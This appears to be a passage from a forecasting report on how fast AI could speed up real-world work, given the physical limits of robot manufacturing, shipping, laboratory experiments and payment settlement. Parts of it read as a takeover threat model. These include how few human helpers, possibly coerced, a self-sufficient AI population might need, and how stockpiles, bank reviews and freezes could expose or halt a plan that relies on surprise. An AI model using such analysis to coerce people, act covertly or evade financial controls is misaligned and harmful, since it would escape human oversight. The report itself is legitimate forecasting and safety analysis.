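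Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. Reaching 100 million from the roughly 10,000 a year that Cotra mentions takes 13.3 doublings, so Lee's range implies a doubling time of nine to 18 months. That is close to the estimates of Binder and of Davidson and Hadshar. Much of Lee and Cotra's disagreement is therefore about when the doublings can begin. Cotra thinks the relevant machines may already exist, while Lee is waiting for a robot that can do what a person can.

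**Tacit knowledge.** Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving behind the machines and textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of specialists know things about their machines that nobody has written down. Cotra answers that companies have good commercial reasons to train AI on this knowledge before any such disappearance, and that future AI may be able to work out the rest by trial and error. Her first answer is stronger, because trial and error in a fab requires waiting for wafers to be made.

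Cotra also thinks very capable AI might skip ordinary robots and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee does not rule this out, but suspects it would take decades.

Cotra doubts that regulation, company culture or physical bottlenecks would delay automation within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI has the necessary abilities. The order backlogs for turbines and memory chips make this look optimistic. She replies that earlier AI systems will already have automated much of the industry by then, so the last step will be short.

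Self-sufficiency also does not imply rapid growth. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra distinguishes three stages. At *adequacy*, machines could just about keep an industry going without people. At *parity*, losing the AI would slow the industry more than losing the people would. At *supremacy*, removing the people would speed it up. An AI population that had only reached adequacy could survive alone but might take many years to double.

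The number of people AI still needs may be a more useful measure of risk than the date when it needs none. Cotra guesses that it needs tens of millions today. She thinks a large AI population with millions of robots might eventually need only thousands, at which point a small group of coerced or willing helpers could be enough. Lee thinks the number would stay far higher because the leftover jobs are scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1 percent of its work, someone has to be in Chile to do it. He therefore expects companies to keep pairing specialized robots with people, and would take a rapid rise in humanoid robots as a sign that he is wrong. Cotra would look for better robotic hands and for more of the chip and power industries running without people.

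## Moving goods by sea, air and land

When a growing industry orders machines or parts that a factory already has in stock, shipping takes up almost all of the wait. For scarce equipment, shipping is a small share of the wait. For example, seven weeks in transit is about 5 percent of the 128 weeks that a power transformer takes to arrive.

### One container from factory to site

Suppose a factory in inland China has a container of machine parts ready to ship to a company near Chicago. Flexport's *Ocean Timeliness Indicator* (2026) tracks the freight company's own shipments from the day the cargo is ready until the container leaves the destination port. In the week to 10 August, the median was 37.6 days for the US West Coast, up from 34 in late February, and 66.1 days for the East Coast, up from 53.6. Rail from Los Angeles to Chicago takes another seven to 10 days, according to Topway Shipping's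 *Shanghai to Los Angeles Full Container Load Transit Times Port Congestion Updates* (2026), and delivery by truck then takes a day or more. The whole journey therefore took about 48 days in August.

The table divides the journey into stages. The rail figure comes from Topway, the sailing time from GoFreight's *Shipping From China to USA 2026* (2026), and the other ranges from Fulfillmen's *The Real Shipping Time from China to US* (2026).

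| Stage | Days | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Truck to the Chinese port | 1–3 | Distance |
| Export documents and booking cutoff | 3–7 | Paperwork, the carrier's deadline |
| Sailing to Los Angeles | 14–18 | Ship speed |
| Unloading and terminal handling | 2–5 | Berths, cranes, yard space |
| US customs | 1–5 | Paperwork, inspection |
| Rail to Chicago | 7–10 | Train schedules, handling |
| Truck to the site | 1–4 | Distance, delivery slots |

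All three companies sell freight services or software, and their ranges look optimistic. The stages up to leaving the US port total 21 to 38 days, and Flexport's median was near the top of that range even before the summer's typhoons. Some of the difference is waiting time in port. In June 2026, containers at Los Angeles waited an average of 3.1 days for a truck and 4.5 days for a train at the dock, according to the Port of Los Angeles' *Operations Report* (2026).

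Getting space on a ship can take longer than any stage in the table. In spring 2025, a Flexport executive told STAT Times (*How is air freight weathering the post–de minimis storm?*, 2025) that shippers making a new booking waited about four weeks for a sailing. A buyer can book while the factory is still making the goods, so this wait delays only those who order at the last minute. Some goods also need an export licence before they can leave.

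A ship traveling at 20 knots covers the roughly 5,700 nautical miles from Shanghai to Los Angeles in 12 days. Trucks add two days and a fast train adds three, so the container needs to be moving for about 17 of the 48 days and spends the rest waiting or being handled.

### The same journey by air

Air freight from China to the US takes five to 10 days door to door, according to ExFreight's *How Long Does It Take to Ship From China to the US?*, and an express courier delivers a parcel in two to seven. iContainers, another freight company, gives nearly the same ranges. The flight takes about half a day, so most of the time goes to paperwork, handling and waiting for space. Couriers' planes fly no faster than other cargo planes, but couriers save time mainly by running collection, customs paperwork and delivery as a single operation. Their shorter delivery times give a rough idea of how much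 time good organization can save.

Moving goods faster by air costs much more than sending them by sea. In early November 2026, shipping a container from China to the US West Coast cost $6,000 to $6,300, while air freight cost $8.50 to $9 per kilogram (Emiliani 2026, *Carriers defend ocean floors as holiday ocean demand subsides and air cargo*). If the container holds 10 tonnes, sea freight costs about 62 cents per kilogram and air freight about 14 times as much. Air freight for a 100-kilogram server worth $300,000 is less than $1,000, or about 0.3 percent of the server's price, but flying a tonne of steel worth $800 would cost almost $9,000.

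Air therefore carries little of the world's trade by weight but much of it by value. *Air Cargo, Trade, and Economic Growth in 2025*, a brief from the airlines' trade association, IATA, puts air's share of trade at 0.8 percent by weight and 29.5 percent by value for 42 countries with consistent records. About 60 percent of products never or rarely fly, because they are too cheap for their weight, are not urgent or would be dangerous on a plane. Others are too heavy. The largest power transformers weigh several hundred tonnes, far more than a Boeing 747 freighter can lift.

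More than 99 percent of the trade in memory chips already goes by air, as does 56 percent of the trade in servers. Congestion at seaports would hardly delay chips, but it could delay the heavy equipment for the data centers that will house them.

### How much air capacity could move at short notice

On 2 May 2025, the US stopped letting parcels worth less than $800 enter duty-free from China and Hong Kong. STAT Times reports that about 200 of the world's 550 active widebody freighters were then flying Pacific routes. Within a week, airlines had cut freighter capacity from Asia to North America by 40 percent, or about 4,000 tonnes a day. They temporarily took 50 aircraft out of service because no other route could absorb so many. They did move some planes to other routes. In mid-May, weekly freighter capacity between Asia and Europe was 74,000 tons, 19 percent higher than a year earlier, according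 to Knowler (2025).

A buyer with enough money could probably redirect a few thousand tonnes of daily capacity within a week or two. Ignoring packaging, 4,000 tonnes is about 57,000 humanoid robots at 70 kilograms each. But in May 2025 the planes were available because their customers had stopped using them. In late 2026, a buyer would have to outbid companies flying in equipment for data centers. Legal 500's *Supply Chain Market Update* (2026) puts flights from Asia to the US at nearly 90 percent full. MundoMaritimo's *Tarifas de carga aérea entre China y Norteamérica alcanzan su nivel más* (2026) reports that air freight from China to North America reached $9.25 per kilogram in November, 65 percent more than in early October.

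High prices attract planes from other routes. DHL's *Air Freight Market Update* (2026) shows that capacity from Asia to North America grew 11 percent in the year to late October while the world total stayed flat. Increasing total capacity takes longer. A supplier dispute has stopped production of Boeing's 777 freighter, and its successor is not due before 2029, according to IBTimes UK's *Air Cargo Demand Growth To Slow in 2027 as Rates Fall* (2026).

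Planes carry too little to replace ships. Ships sailing from Asia to the North American west coast had room for a record 400,000 TEU (20-foot containers) a week in November, according to PortNews' *Asia-US west coast container capacity to hit record 400,000 TEU in November* (2026). At seven tonnes per TEU, that is 2.8 million tonnes a week. Knowler's figure for all cargo planes flying east across the Pacific in a week of May 2025 is 82,000 tons, about 3 percent as much.

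### When a route fails

In December 2023, container lines began avoiding the Suez Canal because the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, were attacking ships in the Red Sea. Sailing around Africa instead adds about 10 days to the voyage between Asia and Europe, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Kontenerowce wracają na Morze Czerwone*.

The detour also requires more ships. A weekly service with a 12-week round trip needs 12 ships, or 15 if the detour adds 10 days each way. The shipping association BIMCO estimates that the diversions raised worldwide demand for container ships by about 10 percent (MarineLink, *Suez Canal Container Ship Transits Rebound*, 2026). Shippers whose goods never went near the Red Sea had to compete for the remaining ships.

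The lines started to return in earnest in July 2026. By early October, 36 percent of the container capacity sailing by either route used the canal, compared with 80 percent before the attacks. On 1 December, the German line Hapag-Lloyd said it expected to complete its return in the first quarter of 2027 (Hürriyet Daily News' *Hapag-Lloyd targets full Suez return in early 2027* (2026)), more than three years after the diversions began. Planning a longer route took little time, but the lines then had to wait years for the Red Sea to become safe enough.

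Typhoons then jammed East Asian ports. Flexport's *A Record Typhoon Season is Removing Capacity from China's Biggest Ports* reports that the queue off Shanghai grew from 24 ships to 139 in the two weeks after Typhoon Dolphin, with waits of five to nine days. The 37.6-day median for early August does not include these delays, because the containers it covers had left China in July. In September, only 27 percent of container ships worldwide arrived on time, and those from the Far East to North America were 6.9 days late on average, according to PortNews' *Global container schedule reliability falls to 27%, lowest since February* (2026).

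Delays like these take a long time to clear because there are few spare ships. The Maritime Executive's *Port Congestion Sets New Record at 4.3M TEU in Stranded Volume* reports that only 0.5 percent of the fleet was idle. The analysis firm Sea-Intelligence estimates that congestion will take seven to 10 months to return to its June 2025 level, according to the Daily Tribune's *Philippine shippers brace for longer Asia port delays* (2026). Delays were worse in the summer of 2021. Shipping from China to the US then took more than 70 days, up from just over 40 before the pandemic, according to the World Economic Forum's *Lost in transit* (2021).

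### What faster thinking can save

An AI can complete export documents in seconds, but it can't change the carrier's booking cutoff. It can also prepare customs papers early. Importers have to send security data to US customs at least 24 hours before the container is loaded, and they can file most of the other papers while the ship is at sea. If customs officers decide to open the container, it has to wait for inspection even if the papers are in order.

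No dataset separates time spent on paperwork from time spent waiting. If paperwork holds up the container for about five of its 48 days, the share of the journey that AI could speed up is roughly 10 percent. Doing that paperwork at 100 times human speed would cut the journey to about 43 days, a speedup of 1.1. An air shipment that takes a week might lose two days to paperwork, which would raise the share to nearly 30 percent but still save at most two days.

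Choosing a fast ship and a truck would save more time, about 13 days, and bring the journey down to 35 days. JCtrans (2026), citing the Shanghai Shipping Exchange, reports that express ships reach the US West Coast in 12 to 15 days and ordinary ones in 19 to 22. A truck with one driver, who may drive for only 11 hours a day, takes three or four days from Los Angeles to Chicago and avoids the longer wait for a train.

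Choosing a punctual carrier also helps. In February 2026, ships of the most reliable alliance, Gemini, ran 1.5 days late on average, compared with 6.6 days for the least reliable, according to Xeneta's *Schedule Reliability Scorecard* (2026). But between June and September, Gemini's share of on-time arrivals fell from 70 to 40 percent, so many customers who chose it for its record would still have had late shipments.

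A competent human shipping agent could make all these choices in an afternoon, so they depend more on money and experience than on thinking speed. A fast AI would have a clearer advantage if it had to re-plan thousands of shipments every time a port closed. If it worked for the ports and shipping lines, it could also shorten the queues. S&P Global (2026) argues that the quickest way to add capacity is to cut the time ships wait for a berth and containers sit in the yard. To do that, many companies would have to share their schedules and follow the same plan, and an AI working for one customer couldn't make them do it.

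### Keeping stock nearby

A buyer can keep shipping time from delaying a project by having the goods delivered before they are needed. Suppose a site uses two containers of parts a day and each takes 48 days to arrive. With 96 containers in a nearby warehouse, the site can start work at once. If it reorders on the first day, new containers begin to arrive just as the stock runs out. Another 14 containers would cover a ship that is a week late.

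If each container holds $50,000 worth of parts, the parts in all 110 containers cost $5.5 million. At 10 percent interest, keeping them for a year costs $550,000, plus storage. This is cheap for a large project, but the planner has to know months ahead what the project will need. Chips lose value if they are stored until a building is ready. Any part that wasn't stocked still has to be shipped, although a courier can deliver a small one within a week.

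Buying ahead can also expose a plan that depends on surprise. In early 2025, companies rushed goods into the US before new tariffs took effect, and first-quarter imports were $193 billion higher than a year before. Air freight carried $157 billion of that increase, according to IATA. A single buyer's stockpile would be far smaller, but suppliers, carriers, customs officers and warehouse owners would all have records of it, perhaps months before the buyer used any of the goods.

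Stockpiling machines does not help an industry grow faster, because they produce nothing while in storage. In Binder's growth model, if machines produce twice their own value in new machines each year, their number doubles every 4.2 months when there is no delay. If every new machine spends 48 days in transit before it starts work, the doubling time rises to 5.1 months. Air freight that took a week would reduce it to 4.3 months, if there were enough planes to carry all the machines.

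## Laboratory work and biological growth

Cells for an experiment may take more than a week to grow, longer than a courier can take to deliver the laboratory supplies. Researchers also often need the result of one biological experiment before they can design the next, so they tend to run experiments in series. An AI that needed new biological knowledge would have to wait for these experiments too, unless it found a shorter series.

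### Why experiments take time

Much of the waiting comes from cell division. *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty's reply to Amodei's essay, gives division times of about 20 minutes for the bacterium *E. coli* in ideal conditions and about a day for human cells. A single cell has to double about 30 times to produce a billion, which could take *E. coli* 10 hours but would take human cells a month. A laboratory that starts with a million human cells needs only 10 doublings, which saves 20 days regardless of how fast its researchers think.

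The table gives ordinary times for some common steps.

| Step | Typical time | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Division of an *E. coli* cell | 20 minutes | Physical floor |
| Division of a human cell | 1 day | Physical floor |
| Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells (cloning) | Up to a week | Cell growth, manual work |
| Sequencing a DNA sample at an outside company | 1–3 days | Shipping, queue |
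| Delivery of a made-to-order gene | 1–3 weeks | Chemistry, queue |
| One generation of mice | 9–11 weeks | Physical floor |
| Lifespan of a laboratory mouse | 2–3 years | Physical floor |
| Five-year follow-up of patients | 5 years, plus recruitment | The question itself |

Some of these steps could become faster. McCarty estimates that using faster-growing bacteria, such as a salt-marsh species that divides every 9.4 minutes, or cloning without living cells could shorten an experiment by a day or two. In patient trials, the usual shortcut is to measure something that changes sooner than survival, such as tumor size, but researchers first have to show that it predicts survival.

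### Rounds of experiments

When each experiment depends on the one before, the total time is

T = n × t

where n is the number of successive rounds and t is the time per round. Ten two-week rounds take 20 weeks, and five take 10.

Better thinking can reduce the number of rounds, n, because a well-chosen experiment rules out more possibilities. It can shorten the time per round, t, only by reducing the time spent reading results and planning. If people spend three days of a 14-day round on those tasks, an AI that does them 100 times faster would finish ten rounds in about 110 days instead of 140, a speedup of 1.3. If the AI also needed only five rounds, it would finish in about 55 days, a speedup of 2.5.

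Running experiments side by side also reduces n, the number of successive rounds, but each further reduction takes more tests. Suppose a biologist wants to find the lowest of 1,024 concentrations at which an enzyme works, and knows that it works at the highest. Testing the middle concentration halves the possibilities, so ten tests in a row find the answer. Running three tests at once divides the possibilities by four, which cuts the number of rounds to five but raises the total number of tests to 15.

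| Tests at a time | Rounds | Total tests | Weeks, at two per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| 31 | 2 | 62 | 4 |
| 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 | 2 |

Running many experiments in parallel works when the biologist knows what to vary. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, head of the research organization FutureHouse, whose laboratory took six months to discover that a project was failing because a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was interfering with a reaction. A thousand copies of the experiment with the same gasket would have failed in the same way.

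Real projects may need many more than ten rounds. R&D World's *A new roadmap for automation in synthetic biology* describes a cycle of designing, building, testing and learning that a single project may repeat hundreds of times over months or years. Two hundred consecutive two-week rounds would take almost eight years, so many rounds must be shorter or overlap.

### Automated laboratories

The best-documented attempt to let an AI run the whole experimental cycle comes from OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes how GPT-5 designed chemical mixtures for making a protein outside living cells. Robots in Boston prepared and tested the mixtures, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. The laboratory tested 29,527 mixtures in six rounds over six months. The best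 one made the protein for $422 a gram, 40 percent less than the previous record of $698.

Each reaction was meant to run for 20 hours, so six rounds would take five days. The project took about 36 times as long. Smith and colleagues do not break down the remaining time, but they mention a good deal of human work. People prepared and loaded the chemicals, reformulated some that the robots could not dispense accurately, and bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested. They could not buy most of the enzymes it proposed. Reactions also sometimes ran longer than planned because the laboratory was busy. Most of the month that each round took was therefore probably not physically necessary, and better organization could make the rounds much shorter.

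GPT-5's share of the improvement is harder to judge. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), the model beat the record within three rounds and two months of getting a computer, a web browser and relevant papers. But one of those papers described the previous record, and the team had just improved the DNA and the cell extract that went into the mixtures. No human team tried the same problem with the same robots, and the experiment covered only one protein. Still, Michael Jewett, whose laboratory at Stanford held the record, called the result "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

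A newer system, AutoDNA, needs less human help. Freedom Bunker's *China's New 'AutoDNA' AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026) summarizes a *Nature* paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents design and carry out DNA experiments from a single typed request, while people only restock chemicals and service the machines. The system ran several procedures at once 3.2 times faster, presumably by keeping its instruments busy, since the enzymes work no faster. This helps a laboratory with many projects more than one waiting for a single result.

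Larger speedup figures usually refer to the number of experiments. AZoM's *Smart Laboratories Use Autonomous Technology to Uncover New Scientific Material* reports that robots and AI at Argonne National Laboratory could speed up discovery tens to hundreds of times. Ian Foster, who helps lead the work, explains that a person cannot run 1,000 experiments at once. In the enzyme example, however, running about 1,000 tests at a time instead of one gives the answer only ten times sooner.

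Fast robots can also produce wrong results quickly. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes laboratories that run day and night but still rely on people to verify their results. *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, said in September that using AI to automate laboratory work was in its "very early innings".

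### When computation can replace experiments

Protein structure prediction is the best example of computation replacing laboratory work. Finding a protein's three-dimensional shape by experiment can take months or years. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts it from the protein's sequence, usually within minutes or hours, and its predictions cover more than 200 million proteins. For many purposes, researchers no longer need to measure the shape.

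AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over about 50 years. It could replace later experiments because people had recorded the results of so many earlier ones in a consistent form. Few other questions in biology have a record like this. In McCarty's example, scientists who move a plant gene into *E. coli* have to test whether the bacterium makes a working protein, because nobody can reliably predict it. When scientists deleted one important gene in mice, about 40 percent died soon after birth, while the rest survived and looked normal.

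In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had designed proteins to attach to 15 biological targets and succeeded with 14, according to TecnoAndroid's *Claude entra in laboratorio*. Two outside companies still had to make and test the proteins. The models may well have saved months, because the researchers would have needed more rounds if most designs had failed.

AI can also help researchers choose which experiments to run. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) describes a group studying immune cells that gave its data to GPT-5 Pro. In the group's own estimate, the model's analysis reduced the risk of wasting many months on unnecessary experiments. But GPT-5 Pro also proposed several new experiments that the group would need to do before publishing.

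A rough calculation suggests that a little more thinking can save laboratory time. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests how well AI models plan the cloning of DNA. At its lowest reasoning setting, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra typically took 1.1 minutes to develop a protocol, and its overall pass rate was 19 percent. At the highest setting, it took 7.9 minutes, and the pass rate was 31 percent. If a pass meant success at the bench, each attempt took a week, and every attempt had the same chance of success, the model would need an average of 5.2 weeks at the lowest setting and 3.3 at the highest. About seven more minutes of thinking per attempt would therefore save almost two weeks. The real saving could be smaller, because the uncertainty ranges of the two pass rates overlap and a model that fails once may well repeat its mistake.

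### A trial with novices

Robots are expensive, and an AI without them would need people to do its laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of how much AI advice helps beginners in a laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025 or the internet alone. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete a series of tasks without human guidance.

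The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the trial can't exclude a moderate effect in either direction. A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

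Language models helped most with cell culture. About 69 percent of participants with the models succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without, and they finished about six days sooner on average. In DNA assembly, the models often gave wrong sequences and materials. Participants with the models first requested materials sooner, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Quick advice shortened planning but did not reliably reduce the number of attempts.

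Newer models may do better, and experienced staff would need less help. Eight weeks is also a short time for a beginner, and the people with language models got further through almost every stage of the work. The trial is good evidence that models with strong scores on biology tests in 2025 did not enable novices to succeed quickly in the laboratory, but it provides little evidence about an AI that directs experts or robots.

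### The first Covid-19 vaccines

Design may be only a small part of a fast medical project, as it was for the COVID-19 vaccine that Moderna developed with the US National Institutes of Health. Scientists in China published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and US regulators authorized the vaccine for emergency use 342 days later.

| Stage | End date | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 13 January | 2 |
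| Making the first batch for trials | 7 February | 25 |
| Checking the batch and preparing the first trial | 16 March | 38 |
| Early trials and preparation of the large one | 27 July | 133 |
| Large trial, up to the first results | 16 November | 112 |
| More data, review and authorization | 18 December | 32 |

Designing the vaccine took 0.6 percent of the total time. Even if an AI had finished the design and the last stage instantly, 308 days would have remained, making the process only 1.1 times as fast. Planning and paperwork also took up some of the time in the other stages, but making the vaccine, vaccinating people and waiting for results would still have taken months.

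Designing the vaccine took two days because researchers had already spent years studying related viruses and developing the underlying technology. Without that work, the same project would have needed many more rounds of experiments. Companies also began large-scale production before the trials ended, and governments covered much of the financial risk.

The large trial had about 30,000 volunteers and needed enough of them to catch Covid-19 to compare the vaccine with a placebo. Doubling the number of volunteers would have roughly halved the wait for those infections. It would not have shortened the four weeks between doses, or the two weeks researchers waited after the second dose before counting cases for the main result.

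Amodei argues that these vaccines took nine months to approve and should have taken about two. Nine months is the time from the first volunteer to authorization. If the two months also start with the first volunteer, the six-week dosing schedule leaves less than three weeks for infections to occur and for analysis and review. The large trial would also have had to start at once, without smaller safety trials first. Approval could have taken less than nine months, but two months would have required a different kind of trial or a greater tolerance for risk.

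### Could biology progress ten times faster?

Amodei predicts that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speedup requires AI to remove at least 90 percent of the time progress now takes. Faster thinking between experiments could not do this alone, so the forecast also depends on better experiments and on many projects running at once.

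His main argument is that a small number of discoveries, about one a year, drive more than half of biology's progress. Most are tools or techniques, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than long searches. Many could also have come sooner. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes. Since most of these discoveries do not depend on each other, AI systems could work on many at once.

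The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks, because part of those 25 years went into experiments to find out what CRISPR does in bacteria. We also know in hindsight which oddity was worth studying, whereas an AI in 1990 would have had to investigate many that led nowhere. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a similar case, in which AI agents picked out an unusual enzyme system from DNA data, but nobody yet knows what it does.

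McCarty thinks many of the bottlenecks are biophysical and that biologists first need faster experiments and better data. DNA synthesis, which most of this work needs, fell from about $20 per base (one letter of the sequence) in 2000 to about 10 cents, but has not become cheaper since 2020. He doubts that automation will spread quickly, because even common experiments often fail when someone repeats them. These are good reasons to expect a slow start, but they do not rule out a tenfold speedup later. Amodei expects AI to invent new methods as well as analyze data, and McCarty suggests several ways to make experiments faster.

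Others find the forecast too low. They object that Amodei imagines AI only somewhat smarter than the best scientists, when it could keep improving and give each bottleneck more thought than humanity has ever given to any problem. Amodei expects AI to improve itself, but thinks the returns to extra intelligence will diminish. He is even open to 1,000 years of progress in five to 10 years, but very skeptical of 100 years in one. Both would mean progress at least 100 times as fast as today's, but one year leaves much less time for successive rounds of experiments.

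The month-long rounds in the GPT-5 project support the more optimistic critics, because the reactions took less than a day. A tenfold speedup seems plausible for research on molecules and bacteria, if laboratories can expand enough to run the extra experiments. It is much less plausible for research on aging, because only three to five mouse-lifespan studies can be run in a row in 10 years, and human studies take far longer. Amodei acknowledges that even if AI doubled the human lifespan within his timeframe of five to 10 years, people might not know it yet.

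## Moving and spending money

Laboratories, freight companies and equipment makers expect payment. An AI can write a payment order in milliseconds, but the payment still has to settle, meaning that the money passes between the banks and the sender can no longer take it back. The recipient also needs a working account, because money can settle within seconds and still be frozen. Then somebody has to sell the recipient goods or labor in exchange for the money.

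### How fast payments settle

| System | Speed | Hours | Limit per payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fedwire (large US transfers) | Immediate | 22 hours a day, Monday to Friday | Just under $10 billion |
| FedNow and RTP (US instant payments) | Seconds | Always open | $10 million |
| ACH (US batch payments) | Usually one or two business days | Business days | Depends on the service |
| Cross-border bank payments of $100,000 or more | 55% within an hour, 93% within a business day | Depends on the banks | Depends on the banks |
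| US share trades | One business day after the trade | Business days | – |
| Stablecoins | Usually seconds or minutes | Always open | Usually none |

Fedwire, the US central bank's system for large transfers, opens at 9 p.m. Eastern time on the evening before each business day and closes at 7 p.m. A bank that misses the Friday close has to wait 50 hours. The Federal Reserve (2025) plans to add Sundays in 2028 or 2029, which would cut the wait to 26 hours if the daily schedule stays the same. Rules impose this wait, since the computers could run all weekend. Most of the large banks that commented wanted Fedwire to open every day, while most small and midsize banks objected to the cost of staffing it. The closure may also do some good, because weekend opening could speed up withdrawals from a bank in trouble.

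FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant payment service, raised its limit from $1 million to $10 million in November 2025, according to Federal Reserve Financial Services' *FedNow Service will raise transaction limit to $10 million* (2025). The private RTP network made the same change in February, as American Banker's *FedNow to raise transaction limit to $10 million* reports. Moving $1 billion therefore takes at least 100 instant payments, or one Fedwire transfer.

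ACH, which carries payroll and bill payments, collects them into batches. The private-sector ACH network and securities settlement systems both settle through a Federal Reserve service that closes half an hour before Fedwire. A fund that sells US shares on a Friday normally gets its cash on Monday, however quickly it decided to sell.

Payments between countries depend on at least two banks. The Financial Stability Board's *G20 Roadmap for Enhancing Cross-border Payments* (2025) is the source of the table's figures for large payments. Smaller payments between companies are slower. Among services that publish their speed, 2.2 percent credit the recipient within an hour and 39.6 percent within a business day.

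Most of the delay comes after a payment reaches the recipient's bank. Half of the payments on the Swift network, which carries messages between banks, get that far within 40 seconds, according to Business Standard's *Swift flags domestic payment delays as cross-border transfers get faster*. Moving the money from there into the recipient's account takes 80 percent of the average journey time. The sender can do little to shorten this step, but the receiving bank can, and Swift credits recent improvements partly to banks automating their internal work.

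A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually a dollar. A holder can send it at any hour, even when banks are closed. But many suppliers still want dollars in a bank account, so the holder may have to sell or redeem the tokens and then wait for an ordinary payment. US regulators are still working out the details of the GENIUS Act, the 2025 stablecoin law. The Legal 500's *Global Payment Matters* (2026) lists a final rule from one banking regulator among the autumn's changes.

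### Accounts and controls

Only banks and certain other institutions with an account at a Federal Reserve Bank can use Fedwire directly, as PYMNTS's *CFOs Confront Real-Time Money Movement as Weekends Go Live* explains. Everyone else has to go through a bank. An AI system is not a legal person, so it needs an account in the name of a person or company. With an automated identity check, a person can open a simple personal account in minutes. A company account often takes days or weeks, because the bank has to find out who owns the company, what it does and where its money comes from.

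More checks follow once the account is open. The times below are rough, and they vary between banks.

| Control | Usual effect | Effect when something looks wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on amount and frequency | None below the limit | The payment fails or waits for approval |
| Transaction monitoring | None | Hours or days while a person reviews the payment |
| Sanctions screening (comparing names with official lists) | Seconds | Hours or days to rule out a false match |
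| Hold on a deposit | None, or a few days | A longer hold |
| Freeze | None | Months or years, until the bank, issuer or authority lifts it |

Most payments go through without delay, so average speeds are a poor guide for a plan that depends on unusual payments. A new customer who suddenly moves a large sum is much more likely to wait than a long-standing customer paying rent. According to Federal Reserve Financial Services' *FedNow Service launches new risk mitigation features and $1 million transaction limit*, banks using FedNow can set different thresholds for the value and frequency of payments for different groups of customers. The Financial Stability Board lists mismatched money-laundering controls among the reasons cross-border payments have not improved faster.

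Faster answers can only partly shorten a bank's review. Suppose a bank asks a company three rounds of questions, and in each round the company takes one day to reply and the bank takes two days to read the reply. The review takes nine days. If an AI replies for the company at 100 times human speed, the review still takes just over six days.

Stablecoins are also subject to these controls, because many issuers can freeze tokens after a transfer. The GENIUS Act requires US issuers to be able to do this when they receive a lawful order. Even if a transfer settles in seconds, the recipient may therefore be unable to move the tokens.

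### Bangladesh Bank, 2016

In February 2016, thieves used the Swift access of Bangladesh's central bank to order payments from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The Daily Star reports that they sent 35 orders, worth $951 million, between 8:36 p.m. on 4 February and 3:59 a.m. the next morning. Only five, worth $101 million, went through. A Sri Lankan bank returned $20 million after it noticed a misspelled name, which left $81 million in the Philippines.

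That money arrived at a branch of the Philippine bank RCBC on 5 February, but most of it stayed there over a long weekend. According to the timeline in the Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism's *What went before the Bangladesh Bank heist* (2020), $22.7 million left the original accounts on 5 February and another $58.1 million left on 9 February. Casino companies and a gambling agent received the money in pesos between 5 and 13 February.

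The defenders lost even more time. Bangladesh Bank had few staff working on its Friday–Saturday weekend and discovered the fraud two days late, partly because of a printer error, according to Financial Advisor's *New York Fed Had Major Lapse in Theft, Bangladesh Says*. Its officials then called the New York Fed all weekend without reaching anyone. They sent stop-payment orders on Monday, according to Financial Advisor's *Printer Error Triggered Race to Halt $1B Cyber Heist*, but Monday was a holiday in the Philippines. RCBC froze the accounts on Tuesday, and an employee later told a Senate inquiry that withdrawals continued after the order.

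A faster thinker could have sent the 35 orders in a second instead of seven hours, but it would probably have gained little, since most of the money then sat in the branch for four days. The same speed would have helped the defenders far more. A freeze that took effect at any time before 9 February would have saved $58.1 million, or 72 percent of what reached the Philippines.

By 2020, Bangladesh had recovered about $15 million of the $81 million. The missing $66 million was 7 percent of the sum the thieves had tried to move. The investigation has been even slower. On 25 November 2026, almost 11 years after the theft, bdnews24.com reported that the deadline for the investigators' report in Bangladesh had been postponed for the hundredth time.

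### Bybit, 2025

North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit around 21 February 2025, according to the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). By early March, they had moved all the stolen ether, the Ethereum network's currency, to new addresses. The Record describes this as only the first step in laundering it.

By 4 March, the hackers had exchanged 83 percent of the ether for bitcoin (cryptonewz, 2025). Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said then that 77 percent of the stolen funds were still traceable and 20 percent were not. Only 3 percent, or $42 million, had been frozen, according to SecurityWeek. Zhou called that week and the next critical for freezing funds, because the money was about to reach exchanges and private dealers.

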